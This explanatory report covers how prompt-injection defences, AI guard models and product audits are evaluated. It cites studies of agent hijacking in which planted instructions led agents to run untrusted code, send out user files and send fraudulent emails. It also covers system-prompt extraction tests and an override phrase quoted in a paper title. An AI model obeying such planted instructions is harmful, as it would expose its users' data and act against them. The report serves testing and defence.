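Prompt injection is often the cause of a leak or a misused tool. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that it is also harder to fix than an ordinary flaw. Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document as one run of text, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest.

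Testers can use a simulated office to check whether an AI agent can be tricked into misusing its tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which its staff gave an agent a legitimate task involving simulated email, files or bank accounts, and planted hostile instructions in the material it would read. They added three harms to an existing public test: running an untrusted program, sending out a user's files, and sending fraudulent emails to the user's contacts. They frequently got the agent to do each one.

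Products sold to protect AI applications need testing too. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, made 11,000 attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions and checked whether three open-source detection products detected them. Two of the products had a built-in alarm for leaked instructions, but neither was effective as its developers had built it.

### Attack success rate

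Testers usually measure security by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 10 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 5%. That figure means little unless the report also says which attacks the testers used, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as a success.

The number of attempts matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input. When CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt each and 80% with 25. An attack that works only 3% of the time has a 53% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts. But a fifth of the attacks still failed after 25 attempts. If each had had a 57% chance every time, nearly all would have succeeded by then, so the 57% average must have combined attacks that usually worked with others that hardly ever did.

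An average attack success rate also doesn't show how much harm each successful attack would do. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files and demand a ransom. A buyer should ask for a separate rate for each harm it cares about.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to a survival rate in a drug trial. People use both to draw conclusions about more than the cases tested. To do that with an attack success rate, testers must define what counts as success, which attack goals the result should cover, and what access and resources the attacker has. Comparing one product's rate after a single attempt with another's after 25 is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. All six researchers work at Microsoft,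 which sells AI products that others attack and rank, but their argument doesn't depend on any Microsoft result.

They also warn about the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose 2% of attacks on an application succeed, and an automated judge recognises all of them but also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate would be about 7%, and most of the reported successes would be failed attacks.

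### Fixed attacks and testers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same prewritten list of attacks for every product. It is cheap, and testers can repeat it after every update. In an adaptive test, testers watch how the product responds and revise their attacks accordingly.

Testing with published attacks and testing with new ones can give very different results. In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already in the public set succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks and holding back the rest. Their best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for.

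Defences sold or published can do well against fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against some of the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including a guard called PIGuard. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks.

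A good score on a fixed list of attacks is a poor predictor of how a product will perform against real attackers, partly because the attacks are public, so developers can train the product to recognise them without making it any better at recognising others. The score is also an average over the list, whereas an attacker uses whatever works best. If a defence stops 99 of every 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of getting through, and one who learns from each failure has a better chance. *PIArena* (2026) compared defences across several sets of tests and found that those effective on one set often failed on another. It warns that fixed attacks alone give "a false sense of security".

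Fixed tests are still worth running. A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether a product fails against well-known attacks, and a product that does isn't ready for use. Rerunning the tests after an update also shows whether the update has reopened an old weakness. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating red teaming in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application.

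An adaptive test depends on the skill of whoever runs it, so a failed attack is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for making models resist prompt injection and tests it with an automated attack search. In most configurations, the search never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper says that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks, though a vendor might have advertised the same result as proof of security.

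### Two error rates for a guard

A guard is a separate filter that tries to detect hostile text before it reaches the main model. Testers judge a guard by its recall (also called the true positive rate), which is the share of hostile texts it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 contracts, 10 of which contain planted instructions.

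| Guard | Hostile contracts flagged, of 10 | Clean contracts flagged, of 990 | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Flags some | 8 | 10 | 80% | 1% | 98.8% |

The only useful guard of the three does not have the best recall, false positive rate or accuracy. One of the others has perfect recall because it flags everything, and the other has a false positive rate of zero because it flags nothing.

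Published tests often leave out one of the rates. A test set that contains only attacks can measure how many of them a guard catches, but not how often it flags harmless prompts. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) acknowledge in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that a guard that always answered "unsafe" would score perfectly on one of their own test sets, which contains only attacks. By contrast, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a community version of LlamaGuard that correctly passed 99.4% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

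To compare guards fairly, testers can apply a policy cap, as with AI-text detectors, and compare recall with false positives held at 1%.

Recall and attack success rate also measure different things. If a guard misses 20% of attacks and the main model obeys 10% of those that get past, the attack success rate for the whole application is 2%. Poor recall may therefore matter little if the model rarely obeys planted text, while a model that often obeys it may still be exposed behind a guard with good recall.

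### Eleven guards on legal contracts

Contract review is a hard case for guards because the other side in a deal writes the text and contracts are full of legitimate commands. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 publicly downloadable guards on 683 private commercial contracts and a public collection of 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. They first counted how many unaltered contracts each guard flagged at its default threshold. They then took 60 contracts from each collection and made nine altered copies of each, one for each kind of planted instruction, giving 540 altered contracts per collection.

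The table shows eight of the guards and, for comparison, a simple text filter. The guards' recall is measured at a threshold that allows 1% false positives.

| Guard | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Recall, private | Recall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 3.0% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
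| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Five-rule text filter | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Some guards behaved almost like the invented ones that flag everything or nothing. DistilBERT and deepset flagged every public contract. The small version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts, but it caught only 3 of the 1,080 altered ones, even with a looser threshold.

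The length of contracts explains part of the problem. Most of the guards process a few hundred words at a time, so the researchers split each contract into passages and counted it as flagged if the guard flagged any passage. The median private contract had 13 passages. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of clean passages, independently of one another, it would flag 12% of clean contracts of that length and 97% of clean contracts as long as the longest, which had 358 passages. A buyer with long documents therefore needs to know the false positive rate per document.

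#### A newer version that did worse

ProtectAI's false positives rose from 4 of the 683 private contracts (0.59%) with version 1 to 414 (60.61%) with version 2. Protect AI's announcement, *NEW to LLM Guard*, had called version 2 "substantially improved" after comparing the two versions on more than 20,000 prompt injections kept out of training. The description suggests that this test set held only attacks, in which case it could not have revealed a rise in false positives.

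False positives also rose on records other than contracts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a university study, ran both versions on harmless records of the kind an AI agent reads while working. From version 1 to version 2, the false positive rate rose from 3.5% to 30.1% on a set of office, travel and banking records, and from 5.1% to 66.9% on a set of customer-service records. With 1% false positives allowed, version 2 also caught fewer of the attacks in the customer-service records, 10.1% against 23.3% for version 1. A deployer that updates its guard automatically could suddenly have much of its normal work blocked.

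#### Five rules against eleven guards

The text filter consists of five patterns that match well-known attack wording. Heimann and colleagues wrote them from public descriptions before they scored any contract. The filter caught every instance of two of the nine kinds of planted instruction and none of the other seven, so its recall was 22.2%.

No guard matched or beat the filter, which is five lines of pattern matching, on both detection and false positives. Horizon Labs' guard caught more than the filter, but its false positive rate was 1% instead of 0.3% or less. A buyer who could accept 1% might reasonably prefer it. Still, a guard should do much better than the filter, and most of these did worse.

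Horizon Labs' recall also needs a caveat, because much of what its guard detected was the presence of an insertion, hostile or not. When the researchers compared each altered contract with its own original, the guard gave the altered one a higher score about 89% of the time if the insertion was hostile and 73% to 83% of the time if it was harmless. For ProtectAI v2, nearly 98% of the variation in scores on private contracts came from which contract the researchers had used, and practically none from what they had planted in it. A supplier whose ordinary contracts score high would face delays every time.

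#### General language models

The researchers also asked two general-purpose language models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, whether each passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Opus scored every altered contract above its original and flagged no clean ones. Haiku did nearly as well, but it also flagged a harmless instruction addressed to AI reviewers more than 80% of the time. When Opus checked only the passages Haiku had flagged, the pair caught 90% of the planted instructions in private contracts with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every passage. The two models also caught some misleading statements that guards aren't built to detect.

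The margin over the guards is large, but Opus's false positive rate of zero is less certain. Haiku's published false positive rates, 1.67% and 5.00%, don't correspond to any whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510, but they match 1 and 3 out of 60. The researchers therefore probably ran the language models on 60 clean contracts from each collection. If so, Opus's true false positive rate could be as high as about 5% in either.

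All three authors work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review software, and the private contracts came from its own business. A finding that off-the-shelf guards fail on contracts suits a company that sells a specialist product. But they published their results for the public collection, their planted texts and the instructions they gave the models, so outsiders can repeat the half of the study that used public contracts. Liu's results for ProtectAI also agree with theirs.

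The study used a fixed set of attacks, so attackers who adapt their methods would probably get more past the language models than these figures suggest. It measured only detection, not whether the planted text would have changed the outcome of a review. According to the paper, few real cases of prompt injection in contracts are on record.

### How results change with the material

The ranking of guards on contracts wouldn't help someone protecting a customer-service agent. Liu tested 15 detectors on three other kinds of material, again allowing 1% false positives. The table shows three of the guards that also appear in the contract study:

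| Guard | Office, travel and banking records | Customer-service records | Emails, tables and code | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 23.9% |
| Horizon Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 31.5% |

A buyer who saw only the test on emails, tables and code would choose PIGuard, even though its results on the office records would justify rejecting it. Liu attributes the difference to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from the email, table and code benchmark. Horizon Labs' training data did not overlap with any of Liu's benchmarks, but its examples resembled the records that agents read.

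Training a detector on an attack didn't help much unless the training examples had the same form as the material it checked in use. PIGuard's training data also contained most of the attacks Liu planted in the customer-service records, but as short separate prompts. Inside the records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't.

False positive rates were more consistent. The guards that flagged more harmless office records also tended to flag more harmless customer-service records. This consistency doesn't extend to very different documents. Horizon Labs' guard flagged fewer than 1% of harmless records in both sets but 12% to 15% of clean contracts.

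Published figures for a guard rarely come with any mention of this dependence. Groq hosts the large version of Prompt Guard 2, and its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives the guard's recall as 97.5% at 1% false positives. None of the four figures for that guard in the table is above 70%. Groq's figure may be right for the material it was measured on, as Workado's 98.3% was, but a law firm can learn almost nothing from it. The developer's page, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, is more cautious and recommends further training on data from the application the guard will protect.

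#### Harmless text that looks hostile

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda compared several detectors, including LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. They scored each detector with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. LLM Guard scored 0.72 on a standard set of 3,986 texts, close to the best result of 0.73. It scored 0.45 on a harder set, whose harmless half contained suspicious-looking words. With 5% false positives allowed, it caught 33% of attacks on the standard set but only 1 of 339 on the harder set.

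A simple model that counts words had the best macro-F1 on the harder set, 0.81, but was among the weaker models on a broader set of harmful and harmless requests. The best model for the harder set also depended on how many false alarms a buyer could accept. At a false positive rate of 1%, a larger language-based model caught 35% of attacks, while the word-counting model caught 23%.

Harmless text that shares many words with an attack is common in some workplaces. It may appear in a security newsletter or a company's policy on using AI. Raising the threshold for flagging text won't necessarily help. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector gave 32% of hard-to-classify harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more out of 1, as high as it gives to real attacks.

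#### Public prompts and new ones

Young's November 2025 study mostly concerns a different kind of filter, which blocks harmful requests from an application's own users. Young ran ten such models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and was higher than Qwen3Guard's on the new prompts.

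Part of the general fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets most prompts through scores higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Over the whole test, it passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would score about 27% on the new mix even if the new prompts were no harder for it, so the change in mix explains nearly all of its fall. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 83%, so its drop to 33.8% does reflect harder prompts.

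Young suspects that some developers had trained their filters on the public prompts, but concedes that the new prompts' style may just have been unfamiliar to the filters. The new prompts were also written for the study in styles expected to get past filters, and because there were only 145, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points. The result is good evidence that a filter can score high on public prompts and much lower on new ones, but a weak basis for choosing between filters.

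Young also found that two filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, a failure that counting right and wrong verdicts could miss. This happened in 13.6% of one filter's responses and 11.1% of the other's, and some of the answers contained the harmful content the filter should have blocked.

### A developer that tested its own guard

Most figures for guards come from their developers, so developers need ways to make them believable. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTraceLab published an evaluation of the company's own HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small guard for Russian and English text. The evaluation has several features that a buyer could ask any vendor to copy.

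They ran their guard and 34 others through the same 19 groups of tests, using each guard's published settings. Theirs came third overall. They had created three of the groups themselves, so they also calculated the ranking without those three, and their guard dropped to fifth.

The guard's developers set aside one collection of conversations before development began and used it once, after the guard was final. The guard caught all 22 prompt injections in it but also flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 56.3%. The rate on a set used during development was 4.3%, so a vendor that reported only that set would have advertised a false positive rate 13 times lower. The gap shows how much a result can change on material the product wasn't tuned to handle. The 56.3% isn't a forecast for ordinary use, because the 71 replies are a small sample, all in Russian and all from conversations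 in which someone was attacking the application.

They also searched their training data for copies of the test cases. Their best headline figure is 99.9% recall on 4,417 Russian prompt injections, and they state beside it that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with the training data.

The evaluation has clear limits, most of which the company acknowledges. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the comparison, the tests included no adaptive attacks, and the training data, private test sets and evaluation code remain internal. But anyone can download the guard and run their own documents through it, which is more useful to a buyer than the ranking. A vendor that offers its guard only as an online service could provide the same opportunity through a trial account.

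### Estimating a rate and searching for a failure

A finding of no problems means something different in a bias test than in a security test. A bias test estimates a rate in a population. Job applicants don't choose their sex or race to defeat the tool, so last year's applicants are a reasonable guide to next year's. If a large test finds no gap between groups, the tester can calculate how big a gap the test might have missed.

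If testers make 300 attempts to break into a system and none succeeds, the rule for clean runs in accuracy tests would put the success rate below 1%, but only for more attempts of the same kind. A real attacker's attempts aren't a random draw from the testers' list. A clean security report means that particular people, with a certain amount of time, access and knowledge of the defence, didn't find a way in. If the report doesn't describe that effort, the buyer can't tell whether the testers found nothing because the product is secure or because they didn't search for long.

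Large-scale testing usually finds security flaws. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. If a small team makes a few hundred attempts and reports no successes, it has probably missed a weakness.

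A single failure also proves more in a security test than in a bias test. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and others may be able to repeat it. Rejecting one woman doesn't prove that a hiring tool is biased, because any tool that selects people will reject some women.

Some tests serve both purposes. In the CAISI competition, the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so a search for flaws can still support a comparison if testers put similar effort into attacking each product. Bias testers sometimes search too. Alexander and colleagues, for example, kept only the everyday scenarios in which an AI agent's choices differed between groups.

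A guard needs both kinds of test. Nobody drafts ordinary contracts to trigger false alarms, so a buyer can use a few hundred of its own documents to estimate fairly precisely how often the guard will interrupt work with false positives. Recall depends partly on attacks that nobody has written yet, so any sample of documents can give only a rough estimate of how much protection the guard will provide.

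For the same reason, a buyer should plan for an attack that gets through. An AI contract reviewer without access to email can't email files to a stranger, whatever text someone plants in a contract. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard's flag should alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, but they warn that a lawyer who receives too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

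## Who does the testing, who pays and what they may see

How hard testers looked for problems before issuing a clean report depends on who hired them, who chose the criteria and how much of the product they could examine. These arrangements also often determine whether a buyer learns of a bad result.

### Kinds of tester

| Tester | Example | Who pays | Who chooses the criteria | Who decides on publication |
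|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial audit firm | Bias audits of hiring tools in New York | The employer or the vendor | City rules set the minimum | The employer, which must post a summary if it uses the tool |
| National laboratory | NPL's tests of face searches for British police | The Home Office | NPL | The Home Office |
| University researchers | Stanford's test of legal research tools | The university and its funders | The researchers | The researchers |
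| Journalists | Lighthouse Reports on Amsterdam's welfare model | The newsroom and its funders | The journalists | The journalists |
| Government body | CAISI's attacks on AI agents | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency |

A buyer can't tell from the type of organisation alone how free the tester was. Universities also test for police forces, as Cambridge did in Essex, and for vendors. Commercial auditors often can't publish. Lam and colleagues report that most audits leave no public record of their results or methods, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality. Journalists can publish what they like, but few companies let them see as much as the city of Amsterdam did.

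Government testing avoids the conflict of interest that arises when vendors pay their testers, but it is hard to scale up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that most governments struggle to recruit enough experts and to keep pace with new products. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, as governments do for audits of company accounts. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test AI and would gain from this arrangement. But the shortage of expertise is real, as New York's enforcement department has admitted.

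### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express, which it advertised as using AI to tell weapons from harmless things such as phones and keys. The company promised "weapons-free zones" in its marketing, and its chief executive repeatedly said in interviews that it had signatures for every weapon. Schools made up half of its business, and more than 800 of them had the scanners by the time the FTC took action.

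In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at the entrances to a professional soccer match in Columbus, Ohio. Three security professionals rated it, and the centre published an overall score of 2.84 out of 3 in March 2022. An Evolv executive welcomed the verdict of a "trusted, fully independent third party".

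#### What the public records contained

IPVM, a company that sells research on security products, then obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents under public records law. The documents included the full, confidential test report, which the centre had released by mistake, according to the television station WCNC Charlotte. IPVM has a commercial interest in exposing weak products, but its main findings are based on emails, drafts and test results that others could request.

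IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites emails about a late payment and a draft contract that names Evolv as the test's "sponsor". Two people familiar with the costs put the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, at a list price of $10,000 each. Neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed the payment when the test report came out.

Evolv wrote successive drafts of the test criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. When the centre thought the list was too short, it suggested adding things Evolv liked to show in demonstrations. After the test, an Evolv executive complained that the results "appear lower than expected". The report went through at least 14 drafts, and the public version was less than half the original length. One edit changed a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will produce" false alerts to say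 that they "may produce" them. The centre hadn't tested large harmless objects such as laptops, although schools had trouble with false alarms on them.

The public version left out the worst results. The Express scanner detected 53% of knives overall, none of some types, and a very small pistol 92% of the time. WCNC Charlotte reports that the scanner missed one kind of gun on two walks. If that was the same pistol, two misses at a 92% detection rate imply about 25 walks. A test that small is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 74% to 99%, so it shows that the scanner can miss such a gun but not how often.

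The published score could hardly reflect these failures. The full report rated eight kinds of metal detection separately, but the public version gave only their average, 2.7. Knife detection scored 1.3, so the other seven must have averaged 2.9. The overall score covered 41 areas, and IPVM found that an icon warning of a lost connection counted as much as detecting knives. If all 41 areas had equal weight, a zero on knives would have lowered Express's overall score only from 2.84 to 2.81.

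#### Evolv's account

Evolv stressed that the test took place on a cold night with the stadium's usual staff, who had no special training, and that the centre had chosen the evaluators. Many laboratory tests lack these strengths. After IPVM's report, Evolv's marketing chief said that vendors normally comment on drafts and that the company had never asked for changes to scores. She said that publishing the details would show people how to get past the scanners.

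The claim about scores is hard to reconcile with her own email, in which she asked the centre the day before publication whether it could delete a low score for the scanner's audible alarm. The centre kept the score. In its reply to IPVM, the centre said that evaluators had approved all changes to their comments and that it had not edited individual ratings. It also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised the result as "third party validation". Neither reply denied that Evolv had paid.

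The evaluators may have been as independent as Evolv said. They found the problem with knives and recommended "full-transparency to potential customers". But they did not control what the centre published, so their independence did little to help people who read only the public version.

Evolv's argument for secrecy has some merit, because a list of knives that pass a scanner would help an attacker. But a single detection rate for all knives would have been very useful to buyers and much less useful to attackers. Evolv said customers could read the full report on request if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Columbus City Schools told reporters that it had not received a copy before buying. In Charlotte, where the school district had spent about $16.5 million, officials said Evolv had been open about the scanner's limits, but neither the district nor Evolv would say when the district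 learned of the test results.

The Charlotte district counted 31 guns on its campuses in the 2021–22 school year and three in part of the following year, after it had installed the scanners. The lower count may mean that the scanners deterred students from bringing guns, but it could also mean that some guns got in unnoticed.

#### The subway trial and the settlement

New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations from July to October 2024. The digital rights group EFF reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. If the knives were the only correct alarms, about 4% of people without a weapon set off the scanner, and 91% of all alarms were false. The figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. The city could have estimated that by sending testers through with weapons.

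The FTC announced a settlement with Evolv in November 2024. It alleged that the company had falsely claimed that its Express scanner detected all weapons, ignored harmless belongings, and was more accurate than metal detectors. In one example, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022 and used it to stab another student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

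Under the proposed order, certain schools could cancel Evolv contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order would also bar Evolv from misrepresenting the scanner's accuracy or "testing, or the results of any testing". It forbids only misrepresentation, although EFF took it to bar Evolv from making any statements on these subjects. A company under such an order would take a serious risk if it again called a test fully independent without mentioning that it had paid for the test.

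### What auditors may see

An auditor's conclusions also depend on access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Error rates and differences between groups on the cases tested | Why the errors occur, and whether customers get the same version |
| Internal data and logs | Whether test cases were in the training data, and how the product did on past cases | How the finished product handles new cases |
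| The model itself | Which features of a case influence the result | Why the developers built it that way, and how people use it |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company ran the tests it describes and left out bad results | The product's actual error rates |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to submit cases of its own choosing and see the outputs. Inspecting the training data or a description of the training method is no substitute, because the same data or method can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They compare testing the outputs to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs even if nobody inspects the parts. Such tests also protect the vendor's trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat them after an update.

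Auditors who see only a system's outputs can't tell what its developer intended or knew. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made Facebook justify the extra weight or drop it.

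They also write that tests of outputs are guaranteed to show how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the vendor gives the auditor the same product it gives customers. Brundage and colleagues call it configuration drift when a vendor keeps the same model but changes the instructions, filters, data sources or tools around it. An auditor can reduce this risk by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of the test cases there.

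The burden of proof affects how much a vendor will disclose. A vendor benefits from handing over as little as possible if the auditor presumes that its product complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to open its records if the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply. New York's hiring law doesn't specify a presumption. Its rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can only be evidence against a presumption. An auditor who presumes that a tool is fair therefore can't get a statistically significant result confirming that it is, however many records the employer provides.

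### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues, who audit hiring tools for the firm BABL AI, designed the "criterion audit", in which an independent outside auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The criteria are public, the auditors have recognised training, and at least part of the result is published. An auditor counts as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays it under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

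The auditor starts by learning what the system does and how the company manages it. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor checks that they are accurate, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The final report states whether the company met each criterion and gives the auditor's overall opinion. The company may read it before publication, but only to correct factual errors and important omissions. In Evolv's case, by contrast, the review of drafts lasted months and the public version left out most of the criteria.

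The wording of a criterion matters as much as who checks it. The Mississippi centre typically required products to detect an object at a stated rate, but Express only had to be "capable of detecting" steel and iron knives over five inches long. A scanner that found one such knife in a hundred would arguably meet that requirement.

BABL AI's own criteria for New York's law have a similar gap, because none of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio. A company could satisfy them all with a ratio of 0.4 as long as it had calculated and disclosed the figure properly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of compliance can't be stronger than the rule it tests against. The criteria still require much more than the law does. Eight cover how impact ratios are calculated, three cover who in the company is responsible for bias, and three cover how it assesses risks. They could prevent some of the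 errors that outsiders found in published hiring audits.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends two weeks with a vendor's documents may be less certain of the findings than one who spends a year inside the company, but both may publish a report called an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels to distinguish such audits. They designed the levels for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and their cost estimates are very uncertain.

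| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, some internal information | Obvious gaps, and failures that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | $1 million or more |
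| 3: high | Several years | The whole model, its training data and all relevant records | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As for level 3, plus inspections of hardware and premises | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues thought only this level was achievable immediately.

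Levels 3 and 4 make little sense for most ordinary applications. Checking whether a text detector works doesn't require inspecting data centres, and a vendor that charges $49 a month, as Workado did, could hardly afford level 1. A useful test of a narrow product can be much smaller. The Stanford researchers refuted a promise of perfect citations with 202 questions and careful reading.

Several ideas behind the levels do carry over. A hiring audit could state which facts the auditor checked and which it accepted from the vendor. It could name the version and settings it covers, and expire when they change. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by the product that behaves best, and a buyer should likewise check that the audited version isn't more expensive than the one it is buying. They also warn that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system, so a buyer that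 connects a contract-review tool to its email needs to test the two together.

### What certificates and control lists attest

In accreditation, an official body examines the certifiers that issue management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced one such scheme, which began in February 2025. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust that a certifier checked the management system competently, but it provides no measurement of the product itself.

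Lists of security controls are more specific about AI but also concentrate on processes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers what auditors should check at companies that build AI applications. For security testing, the auditor confirms that the company has a testing strategy, covers threats such as prompt injection in its tests, tracks the results and fixes what it finds. The guidelines on filtering hostile input go further, because the auditor also verifies the filters against several kinds of attack. They don't set the share of attacks a filter must catch or a limit on how many harmless texts it may block.

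These checks are useful. A vendor that never tests for prompt injection would fail them, and once the auditor has confirmed that red-team reports exist, a buyer could ask to see them. But two vendors could both pass even if their guards differed as much as the best and worst in the contract study.

The guidelines also tell auditors to check whether a vendor's existing security reports covered any AI risks. Two common ones are SOC 2, a US report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. A company can hold both for its ordinary systems even if no one has examined its AI product.

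In March 2026, an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that some of these documents were worthless. The writer accused Delve, a US start-up that helps companies obtain certificates, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them, and said the auditors then approved the reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats these claims as unproven and warns that companies may be liable if the certificates they relied on are flawed.

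The allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001 rather than AI certificates, but Delve also offers help with ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard, in its AWS Marketplace listing. A buyer can easily ask which firm signed the report, confirm with the accreditation body that the firm is accredited, and ask the vendor for one or two of the underlying records. These checks would expose a careless forgery, but perhaps not an accredited firm that approves everything.

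### Singapore's pilot and the accreditation of testers

Singapore has tried to expand testing of the products themselves. In February 2025, its digital regulator, IMDA, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications served ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve applications were for internal users and five were for external users. A person remained involved in the process in 12 of the 17.

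The pilot's ground rules addressed several weaknesses of certificates. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application. It had to test the whole application instead of only the underlying model, and to measure the application's behaviour instead of checking compliance with procedures. The application also had to be in use or being prepared for use.

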